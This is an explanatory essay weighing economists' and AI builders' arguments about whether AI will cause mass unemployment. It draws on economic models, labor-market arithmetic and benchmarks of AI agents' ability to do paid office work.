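Even a task that people do better than AI may be given to AI. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a job as a sequence of steps. A person has to check the result when AI does a single step, but when AI does several consecutive steps, called a chain, the person checks only the final output. Adding a step to the chain therefore requires no extra checking, though it makes the chain more likely to fail.

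Suppose an analyst has to calculate some figures and then write a report. She can do the figures herself in 35 minutes. Checking anything the AI produces takes her 30 minutes, and she makes it start again if she finds a mistake. The AI gets the figures right 80 percent of the time and the report right 90 percent of the time. If she gave it only the figures, she would spend an average of 37.5 minutes checking them, so she is better off doing them herself. If she does the figures and the AI writes the report, she spends about 68 minutes in all. If the AI does both and she checks only the finished report, she spends about 42 minutes, so she gives it the figures too, even though she is better at them.

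Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Claude. The same kind of step was more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also did the neighboring steps. Among workflows with equal exposure, AI did less where the exposed steps were scattered. For many occupations the researchers had a language model order the tasks, but its orderings largely matched those that practitioners had documented. The findings fit the theory but don't prove that chains are the cause. Both sides can draw on them, because scattered human tasks protect a job better than exposure scores suggest, but a single human task surrounded by automated ones may offer little protection. The theory also implies that AI can improve for some time with little effect until longer chains become worthwhile and firms abruptly reorganize.

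Garicano, Li and Wu (2026), in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, ask instead how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. A bookkeeping clerk records transactions and reconciles ledgers, and software can take over either task without disturbing much else. An accountant interprets tax law for a particular client, signs the audit that a bank will rely on, and is legally responsible if the audit is wrong. In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6 percent over the decade to 2034 and that of accountants and auditors to grow by 5 percent. These are forecasts, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

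Travel agents are a better test because the change has already happened. Booking flights was easy to separate from giving advice, and the occupation now employs over 60 percent fewer people than at its peak during the dot-com boom. The remaining agents moved to planning expensive trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87 percent of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99 percent in 2025. Garicano is right that machines took the weak part of the job and left the strong part, but the strong part needed fewer than half as many people.

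Some jobs are hard to split between AI and people because nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A Chinese customer service company told Garicano's co-author that constantly switching between AI and human agents would cost too much. In other jobs, doing one task improves another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And when contributions are hard to tell apart, clients and regulators want a person to answer for the result.

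On these grounds Garicano dismisses Amodei's forecast as confusing tasks with jobs. His argument is persuasive for senior staff but much less so for the juniors Amodei had in mind. A first-year associate at a law firm rarely signs the advice or is responsible for the client relationship, and the firm already separates her document review from the partner's work. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. Garicano himself grants that the disruption of junior career ladders is real. Under the theory of bundles, Amodei could therefore be right about many entry-level jobs but wrong about double-digit unemployment.

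### Money spent elsewhere

Jobs lost in one industry can reappear in another. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, clients who used to buy 100 reviews at full price now buy 141 at half price, so they spend 29 percent less on reviews. If they spend the savings on things that take as much labor per dollar, they create 29 hours of work elsewhere, as many as the reviewers lost. With an elasticity of 2, clients spend twice as much on reviews and have less for everything else, so the extra hours of reviewing come at the expense of other industries. In this simplified economy, elasticity affects which industries have the jobs, while the total number of jobs depends on whether the money people save goes to pay other people.

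If half of the saving went to products that AI makes with almost no labor, and the companies selling them hired nobody with the proceeds, only about 15 of the 29 hours would return. The economists' case therefore depends on people wanting to buy many things from other people.

In *What will be scarce?*, Imas uses the term "relational sector" for work in which the human is part of what the customer pays for, including teaching, nursing, therapy, live performance and handmade goods. He expects spending to move there as AI makes other things cheap, much as it moved from food to factory goods and services when farming became more productive.

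In experiments described by Fortune (2026), Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good once they learned that a random group of others could not have it. In later work by Imas and Graelin Mandel, this premium fell by half when a machine had made the good, according to Silicon Continent. The experiments support the claim that human origin can add value, but they are far from showing that customers will pay for millions more teachers or craftsmen at wages an office worker would accept. A premium for exclusive goods is also weak evidence about demand for nursing, which most people want to be widely available.

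### Where AI builders attack the argument

The economists' case assumes that some tasks will stay with people, while Amodei expects better models to take over those tasks quickly. Garicano's best answer is that some decisions need a person with authority. Someone has to decide when the marketing department and the engineers want the same money, or when a contract doesn't cover what has happened, and people accept the decision partly because they can sue or fire whoever made it. Better reasoning would not give an AI system that authority, though Garicano concedes that new laws and institutions could in principle. But the need for authority protects relatively few people, because one manager can answer for the work of many AI systems. Garicano also sees a danger short of full automation. Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026) summarizes his view that if coordination becomes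 cheap enough, AI will do more of the tasks and leave people with only the "shells" of their jobs, which many more workers could do and which would pay less. If AI could do every task more cheaply than people, economists would need a different argument.

Demand also has to rise enough, and soon enough, when prices fall. Tawil reports that people alarmed about job losses worry demand will not grow enough to employ everyone who wants work. Their case is stronger on timing than on the eventual amount of demand. A company can cut its staff in a quarter, while its customers may take years to find uses for cheaper legal advice, and other companies may take years more to build products around it. In the example with an elasticity of 2, the firm needs only 50 hours of labor until the new orders arrive. Unemployment could therefore rise sharply even if employment later ended up higher than before.

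Finally, displaced workers have to be able to take the new jobs, which even optimistic economists accept will be hard. Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, expects no mass unemployment but warns of "disruptive transitions to new industries". Tawil makes the builders' case that physical and social work may grow without being open to the office workers who need it. A paralegal, for example, cannot become a nurse without years of training and a license.

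Automation can make it harder or easier to move to a new job. Gans draws on work by Autor and Neil Thompson, who ask whether a machine removes the expert or the routine part of a job. When software does routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is exceptions and difficult clients, so pay can rise while fewer people qualify. When software does the most demanding part, more people can do the job, and employment can rise while pay falls. A displaced office worker would find the second kind of job easier to get, but it would probably pay less than her old one.

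## How AI could leave workers without jobs to move to

Displaced workers could fail to find other jobs for two reasons. AI might learn each new job as it appears, leaving no work that people do better. Or AI might eliminate jobs faster than people can move to others, even if there is eventually enough work for everyone. Amodei worries about both. The difference matters for his forecast because, in standard economic theory, only the second leads directly to high unemployment.

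### If AI can also do the new jobs

When Korinek warns that workers would have "nothing to switch to", he means that the reinstatement effect would fail because AI would do the new tasks too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, explain why this could happen. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can perform every task people can. They divide jobs into much smaller pieces than economists usually do, such as recalling a theory or noticing that a student looks confused. Divided this finely, a new job only recombines old pieces. Prompt engineering, the work of writing instructions for AI systems, is a recent occupation, but it consists of deciding on a goal, writing a draft, reading the result and judging whether to try again. If AI could already do all of these, it could do the new job without a person. The growth of new work since 1940 doesn't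 contradict this argument, because the machines of that period could do few of the pieces.

In Korinek and Suh's model, machines steadily become able to do harder tasks as AI progresses, and wages rise at first. In one example, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor. The wage rises almost sevenfold by the time machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, because output has grown and still depends on people for the rest. As the share rises from 83 to 91 percent, the wage falls by about 85 percent, because too many people are competing for the few tasks that machines cannot do. Rising wages therefore would not rule out a later collapse, which could happen before AI can do everything.

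Wages also depend on whether there is a limit to how difficult human tasks can be. If there is no limit and enough hard tasks remain, wages rise forever. If there is a limit, as the finite computing power of the brain suggests, machines eventually reach it and can do every task. Korinek and Suh simulated this happening within 5 years and within 20 years, the two ends of a range that Hinton gave in 2023. The economy grew about ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario, but wages collapsed as full automation approached.

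Another of their scenarios is closer to Amodei's forecast. AI quickly automates a large batch of tasks, such as office work, but many others still can't be automated. Wages collapse at first, then recover once businesses have built up enough capital to make labor scarce again. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios, warns that overly rapid automation may lower wages "even if full automation is never reached".

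### Why people would still have work, and what it might pay

Economists often reply that people would have work even if AI were better at everything, because of comparative advantage. Suppose an hour on an AI server produces 100 letters or 20 contract reviews, while a person produces two letters or one review an hour. The server is far better at both, but it gives up five letters for each review it does, while the person gives up only two. It therefore makes sense for the person to review contracts and leave the server more time for letters.

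This gives the person work but does not guarantee a living wage. If a server rents for $4 an hour, it produces reviews at 20 cents each, and no client will pay a person more than that. A person who completes one review an hour can therefore earn at most 20 cents an hour. If servers were so scarce that they rented for $400 an hour, the same work could pay up to $20 an hour. Transformer notes that wages could fall below what people can live on if AI labor is much cheaper.

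In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo applies this principle to a whole economy. He is a Yale economist who developed the task model with Acemoglu, and he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. The paper assumes that AI can do all work, including therapy and other care, if it has enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. Under these assumptions, nobody can earn more in the long run than the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Wages stay above zero because computing power always has other uses, but they stop rising with the economy, and labor's share of national income falls toward zero.

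AI eventually takes over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and advancing science, though people may help with it. Other work, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance, may stay entirely with people. Restrepo presents this only as a possibility, although Fortune (2026) reported it as an argument that most human work won't be automated. He reasons that businesses would leave this work to people because so many would be available at such low pay that automating it would not be worth the computing power.

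Restrepo also proves a more hopeful result, that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce and be better off. But some workers could still lose heavily while others gained, and the proof fails if the zone would have to compete with AI businesses for scarce land or energy. The pre-AGI economy in the proof also has no computing power. Workers in Korinek and Suh's model end up in a similar position, earning only what they could have produced before machines did any tasks. Wages in both models could therefore fall below today's, which depend on a great deal of machinery.

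In Restrepo's model, how abruptly wages change depends on what limits AI. If computing power is scarce, businesses automate gradually and total wages keep rising. But if computing power is plentiful and only the know-how is missing, each breakthrough can eliminate a kind of work at once, and pay drops suddenly for workers with no other tasks left.

### Low pay, leaving the labor force and unemployment

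In these models, wages fall until employers are willing to hire everyone who wants a job. If AI could do all work cheaply, standard theory therefore predicts very low pay rather than mass unemployment. Some people would refuse to work for so little and leave the labor force, living on savings, a pension or a partner's income.

Amodei's prediction of 10–20 percent unemployment therefore requires a further assumption, either that wages don't fall enough for employers to hire everyone who is looking, or that people take a long time to find the jobs that exist. Wages could stay too high because of a legal minimum wage or because workers hold out for their old salaries. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither follows from the claim that AI can do all work.

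The same number of lost jobs can produce different unemployment rates, depending on how many of the people who lose them keep looking for work. In a labor force of 170 million with 4 percent unemployment, about 163 million people have jobs. If 10.2 million of them lose their jobs and all keep looking, unemployment rises to 10 percent. If half of them stop looking, it rises to 7.2 percent, and if they all stop, it rises to 4.3 percent. In every case, the share of adults with jobs would fall from 59.3 percent, the November 2026 figure in Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), to about 55.6 percent.

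The November figures were a mild example of falling unemployment in a weak job market. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the US lost 6,000 jobs, but unemployment still fell to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by 178,000. Over the year, the labor force shrank by 1 million, and hourly wages rose 3 percent while prices rose 3.7 percent. AI is not necessarily the cause. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), economist Dean Baker points to near-zero net immigration, which means the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

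### How far layoffs or hiring would have to move

Rapid job losses can raise unemployment even when there are enough jobs. The level depends on two monthly rates. The separation rate, *s*, is the share of employed people who leave or lose their jobs, and the job-finding rate, *f*, is the share of unemployed people who find one. If *u* is the unemployment rate, *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force becomes unemployed each month and *fu* stops being unemployed. Unemployment holds steady when these flows are equal:

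*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*)

The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago estimates both rates. Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Hiring Rate for Unemployed Workers* lists a separation rate of 2.07 percent and a job-finding rate of 45.42 percent for February 2026. The formula gives 4.36 percent unemployment, against an official rate of 4.4 percent. The fit is close partly because the Chicago Fed scales its estimates to match official unemployment. It also counts unemployed people who leave the labor force as if they had found jobs. At these rates, unemployment closes almost half the gap to its steady level each month, so the formula works well for changes that last a year or more.

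The table changes one rate at a time and keeps the other at its February level.

| Steady unemployment | Separation rate needed | Job-finding rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4% (February 2026) | 2.07% | 45.4% |
| 10% | 5.05% (2.4 times as high) | 18.6% (down 59%) |
| 20% | 11.4% (5.5 times as high) | 8.3% (down 82%) |
| Actual range since 2008 | 1.92% to 4.00% | 17.9% to 57.9% |

Layoffs alone are unlikely to raise unemployment to 10 percent. The separation rate would have to rise well above its highest level since 2008, which was 4.00 percent in April 2020 according to Trading Economics' *United States Chicago Fed Layoffs and Other Separations Rate*. A hiring slump could raise unemployment to 10 percent without any extra layoffs if the job-finding rate fell to 18.6 percent, and it has been slightly below that at least once since 2008. Smaller changes in both rates would also be enough, for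 example if separations rose by half and job finding fell by nearly 40 percent. Unemployment of 20 percent, the top of Amodei's range, is much harder to reach. Even with separations at their April 2020 rate, the job-finding rate would have to drop to 16 percent, lower than at any time since 2008.

In 2009, unemployment reached about 10 percent, although separations never rose as high as in April 2020. The formula implies that fewer than 36 percent of unemployed people found work each month, so weak hiring was a large part of the problem. In 2020, unemployment jumped by about ten percentage points in a single month. The scaled separation rate can't explain so fast a rise, so the formula is unreliable for shocks that sudden. Unemployment was below 10 percent again by August, largely because employers recalled people they had laid off temporarily. A company that had replaced its staff with AI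 would have little reason to recall them.

Recent increases in unemployment have also come mostly from weak hiring. The Chicago Fed's *A Closer Look at the “Low-Hire, Low-Fire” Labor Market* (2026) attributes almost 80 percent of the rise since early 2023 to unemployed people finding jobs more slowly. That is consistent with employers using AI to avoid filling vacancies, but equally consistent with any other cause of cautious hiring.

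The losses Amodei predicts in entry-level office work could not keep unemployment at 10 percent if people kept finding jobs as quickly as they did in February. To raise the separation rate to 5.05 percent, AI would have to add roughly 4.9 million separations a month. That is nearly three times the 1.7 million people US employers laid off in November 2025, about 1.1 percent of workers, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. At that pace, AI would eliminate 13 million jobs, half of ITIF's upper limit for entry-level white-collar work, in less than three months. Unemployment could stay at 10 percent after that only if hiring fell sharply across the economy or the losses spread to many other jobs.

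### The same jobs over one, five or fifteen years

Suppose AI permanently eliminates those 13 million jobs, and everyone who loses one eventually finds other work. Unemployment then depends, as before, on how fast people lose their jobs and how long they search for new ones. The table shows how high unemployment would peak if it started at 4 percent.

| Period of losses | Jobs lost per year | Peak with a six-month search | Peak with a two-year search |
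|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 13 million | 7.8% | 11.6% |
| 5 years | 2.6 million | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| 15 years | 0.9 million | 4.3% | 5.0% |

The same losses bring either a severe recession or a rise that most people would hardly notice.

The table probably understates how much speed matters, because it treats search time as fixed. When 13 million people look for work in the same year, they compete for the same openings and each takes longer to find one. Over fifteen years, employers could eliminate many of the jobs without layoffs, by not replacing people who retire or leave. Graduates looking for a first job would then be hurt most.

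### Why companies might automate too much

Companies might automate so much that they hurt even their own profits. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry of identical firms that each decide what share of their workers to replace with AI. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's products, so each layoff reduces the industry's sales. The firm that makes the layoff keeps all the savings, but its competitors bear most of the lost sales.

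In the model's example, a task costs $100 when a person does it and $30 when AI does it, so a firm saves $70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 through another job or benefits, and would have spent half of the other $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses only $5.

Fitting AI into the business costs almost nothing for the easiest task, but the cost rises steadily to $100 for the hardest. Each firm automates until this cost reaches $65, when it has replaced 65 percent of its workers. The seven firms would earn the most together if they all stopped at a cost of $35, with 35 percent of workers replaced. When they all go on to 65 percent, each gains only about a quarter as much profit from AI as it would have at 35 percent. All seven can foresee this, but a firm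 that held back alone would give up the savings from further automation and still suffer from its competitors' layoffs.

The problem gets worse as the number of firms grows. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for the group, and on these figures they gain no profit from AI. A monopolist bears the whole loss of sales, so it doesn't automate too much. Of the policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on each automated task fully solves the problem.

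The result depends heavily on how much income displaced workers recover. If they recover all of it, firms automate the right amount, and if their new jobs pay more than the old ones, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect incomplete recovery because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. That is good evidence about those workers but weaker evidence about total spending, since automation may raise other people's incomes. The basic model also leaves out how owners and AI suppliers use their money. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add spending by owners, the excess automation shrinks but does not disappear under the conditions they consider realistic.

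The model does not predict an unemployment rate. In its basic version, firms produce as much as before but charge lower prices, so the harm is wasted profits and lost wages more than a collapse in production. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a weakness in the economy and accept that it may remain too small to detect if people find new work quickly enough.

### How economists reply

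One reply is that falling wages limit the damage by giving firms less reason to automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas accept that this would reduce excessive automation, but point out that wages would have to fall close to the cost of AI to end it. The reply therefore works better against the prediction of mass unemployment than against the worry that people will become poor.

Governments can also replace lost spending. The Federal Reserve can cut interest rates, and Congress can send people money, as it did in 2020. In the layoff model, a universal payment restores sales but doesn't change how much firms automate. The payment would create few jobs, however, if AI could supply most of what people bought with it. Tawil adds that American policymakers have largely failed to retrain or compensate workers who lost jobs to robots and trade, and that current policy aims to speed up the spread of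 AI.

New demand for workers has begun to appear, but it is small compared with the losses Amodei predicts. Manufacturing added 13,000 jobs in November 2026, helped by investment in AI, according to Rainey. A loss of 13 million office jobs over five years would average about 217,000 a month.

The economists' best reply is that companies cannot cut jobs that fast, because they need years to fit a new technology into their work. If the losses are spread over fifteen years, unemployment hardly rises, even on ITIF's high count of jobs. But Restrepo expects that when computing power is plentiful, firms will experiment in the background and adopt AI as soon as an application works. If many firms reached that point at about the same time, jobs could disappear suddenly after years of slow adoption.

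## Tests of whether AI can do real jobs

Companies can automate suddenly only if AI works well enough. Researchers test this by giving AI systems work that employers or clients would pay people to do. Most of these systems are agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. In March 2026, the best AI matched or beat experienced professionals on 83 percent of tasks in one well-known test but completed about 4 percent of projects in another.

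### How long a task AI can finish

METR measures AI progress in human working time. A model's time horizon is the length of task, counted by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that take people from one second to 30 hours. They timed professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times on each one, and had a computer score the results. They then fitted a curve for the chance of success, *p*:

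*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter than the horizon. If they are five times shorter, a model with a five-hour horizon completes one-hour tasks 80 percent of the time and 25-hour tasks 20 percent of the time.

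Time horizons grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in early 2025, doubling about every seven months. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes by the end of 2025, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster doubling time of four months. A month of work, about 167 hours, is roughly five doublings beyond Opus 4.5. Models would reach that level in late 2028 if horizons double every seven months, or in about the third quarter of 2027 if they double every four. Both dates fall within Amodei's forecast period, though a model at that level would still fail half of its month-long tasks.

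Some of the growth on METR's chart, which people often share as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce (Transformer, *Against the METR graph*), was easier to achieve than it looks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with little real improvement. Going from 30 minutes to five hours required much more, and Opus 4.5 was already well past 30 minutes. The measurements also become less certain as horizons lengthen. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

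METR's tests measure the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people who are new to the work. When METR gave its own software problems to outside contractors, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI results matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Work within a five-hour horizon might therefore take an experienced employee an hour or less. A graduate in the first month of a job is also a newcomer, so the measure suits entry-level jobs better than senior ones.

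Models do worse on what Kwa and colleagues call "messier" tasks, such as those in a changing environment or without clear feedback. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America reports, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easiest when a computer can check the answer. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, to be a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

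### Why two tests of paid work disagree

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that math and coding account for about 40 percent of the effort in AI testing but only 3.5 percent of US jobs. Two tests from late 2025 cover a much wider range of occupations.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test, which OpenAI built. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Each task comes with full instructions, often with reference files, and requires a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled products from the AI and a human expert. Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round.

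The second test, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), uses 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Design, video, architecture, data analysis |
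| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| AI succeeds if | Graders rate its work equal to or better than the expert's | A client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best result, fall 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best result, March 2026 | 83% | about 4% |

The gap widened from 45 to 79 percentage points in about five months. On the Remote Labor Index, which scores agents on 230 of its projects, the increase was about three accepted projects.

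Missing context doesn't explain the difference, because both tests supply the instructions and files and exclude work that requires talking to other people. The projects' greater length explains only part of it. If AI succeeds at 83 percent of seven-hour tasks, and a 29-hour project is about four such tasks in a row, its success rate should be around 46 percent for a 29-hour project and about 74 percent for the median project, which is shorter. Both rates are far above the actual 4 percent.

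Most of the gap therefore probably comes from differences in the kind of work and in how much a single flaw matters. Before Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its layouts, more than half of the PDF files it produced contained stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. A grader might still prefer a financial report with an ugly chart if the analysis is better than the expert's, but appearance is much of what a client pays for in an animation or a set of architectural drawings. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out back-end programming, one of AI's strengths, because evaluators cannot easily judge it on the test's web platform.

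GDPval more closely matches the jobs in Amodei's forecast. Its experts had worked at employers such as Goldman Sachs, PwC and the law firm White & Case, and junior analysts rarely produce animations. But the 83 percent figure measures only how often AI did at least as well as an expert when given complete instructions, not how poor its work was in the other 17 percent of cases. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on a company's own software or on unwritten knowledge, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the instructions contained less context.

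### Tests on an organization's own work

Two tests from November 2026, in which organizations tried AI on their own jobs, show that AI can still do well on separate tasks but fall short on the work around them. The tests cannot show whether the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index has closed, because they covered different kinds of work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks inside the company without human help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks that would take four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The kind of task mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring model training,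 but 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI's researchers are unusually skilled with AI and have very large budgets for it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. An ordinary company might get less from the same agents, but much junior office work is easier than AI research. The success rates would also overstate how well agents do research work overall if staff mostly gave them tasks they expected the agents to complete.

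These rates imply a horizon of roughly two to three hours, shorter than the one METR measured for a model released almost a year earlier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80 percent success and finds that the horizons forecasters extrapolate from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as proof that the forecasts are badly inflated. But METR timed newcomers, and if OpenAI's estimates reflect how fast its own staff work, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could account for much of the gap. It is harder to explain this way Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

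Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies a stricter standard. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant context themselves, and the researchers judged the results as they would an employee's. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent on the grading criteria.

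In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, 17 points more than its predecessor scored the month before. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings. A research report can satisfy most of the criteria and still be unusable if it misses the main result. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center, which suggests that some of Epoch's work is closer to automation than the overall result implies.

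### Reliability and the cost of checking

An AI system can be capable of a task without being reliable enough for an employer to use it unsupervised. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. They measured whether agents got the same result on repeated runs, still performed well after small changes such as reworded instructions, and could predict when they were likely to fail. They separately scored how much damage the agents' failures would do.

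One score for consistent results on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of an agent's runs that succeed. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time overall. The first always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, so *p* is either 1 or 0 and it scores 1 on every task. The second completes every task on half of its attempts, so *p* is 0.5 and it scores 0 on every task. An employer can give the first agent the tasks it always completes and have people do the rest, but someone has to check everything the second agent does.

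Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, even as accuracy rose considerably. Their paper dates from February 2026, so it does not cover the strongest current models, but its results help explain why rising test scores had not yet led to equally rapid automation.

Small error rates matter because they compound over the steps of a task. If an agent has the same chance of getting each step right and never notices its mistakes, its chance of finishing without an error is the per-step chance raised to the power of the number of steps.

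| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Suppose a junior analyst compiles a report with 100 figures, spending five minutes on each, or a little over eight hours in all. An AI system produces the same report almost instantly and gets each figure right 99 percent of the time. On average, one figure is wrong, but nobody knows which, so someone has to check them all. At two minutes per figure, that takes three hours and 20 minutes. The firm saves 60 percent of the analyst's time but still needs a person for every report.

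Raising accuracy to 99.9 percent, with a tenth as many errors, doesn't shorten the checking if the firm still wants every figure checked. The firm saves that time only when it trusts the system enough to stop checking, or when the system can flag its own doubtful figures. If it flagged five figures, and any errors were nearly always among them, checking would take ten minutes. Reliably flagging likely errors could therefore matter more for jobs than another small gain in accuracy. Until then, whoever checks the report has to recognize a wrong figure, which favors experienced staff over the juniors who used to compile it.

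Real agents don't fit the table exactly, because they catch some of their mistakes and other mistakes lead to more. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which models that answered without reasoning first were more likely to make errors after earlier ones. Qwen3, a Chinese model, stayed fairly accurate even at the hundredth step when it reasoned before answering.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses the same arithmetic. If an agent has a constant risk of a fatal mistake for every minute the task would take a human, its success rate halves each time the task grows by the length of its horizon, and it completes 80 percent of tasks about a third as long as its horizon. METR's later figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 55 minutes at 50 percent success and 20 minutes at 80 percent, fit this well. Kwa and colleagues found ratios between a quarter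 and a sixth, which means agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant risk would imply.

### What exposure scores measure

GDPval covers less than 5 percent of US occupations, so forecasts for the whole economy usually rely on exposure scores. The 2023 study of GPT-4 used O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. Human raters and GPT-4 counted a task as exposed if they judged that an AI tool would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. By adding up the exposed tasks in each occupation, the researchers estimated that about 19 percent of workers had at least half of their tasks exposed. The study's figure of 46 percent also counts software built around the model.

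Raters can produce an exposure score without anyone completing the task, and the score depends heavily on who does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores*, a June 2026 review by Lund, Euyang and colleagues, describes a study that applied the same rules with three newer AI models as raters. The models' average exposure scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Their scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work.

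Lund and colleagues also object that forecasters still use the 2023 scores, although AI has improved much since then. On an index that combines many tests, the best models now score 26 percent higher than GPT-4 did, so the old scores understate what AI can do. A fixed list of tasks also leaves out new kinds of work. It misses much of what connects one task to another, such as unwritten knowledge and trust between colleagues, so the scores are a poor guide to whether an employer could do without the person. The errors from outdated scores and missing connections partly offset each other, but nobody knows by how much.

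Newer methods solve some of these problems. Wan and colleagues had a language model play the part of a worker who uses a chatbot, and estimated the time saved at each step of a task. They found that in 47 percent of occupations, workers could save substantial time on at least half of their tasks. Anyone can check the reasoning behind each estimate and rerun the method on a new model. But the estimates come from simulated workers, so they leave out problems such as difficult colleagues. Wan and colleagues identify privacy rules and companies' own software systems as the main obstacles to saving more time, apart from inherent limits such as physical work.

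### From tasks to jobs

METR's time horizons, GDPval and the recent gains at OpenAI support the AI builders' view that AI is rapidly learning the tasks that make up office jobs. The Remote Labor Index, Epoch's conclusion and the Princeton measurements support the economists' view that being able to do a collection of tasks doesn't yet mean AI can do a whole job.

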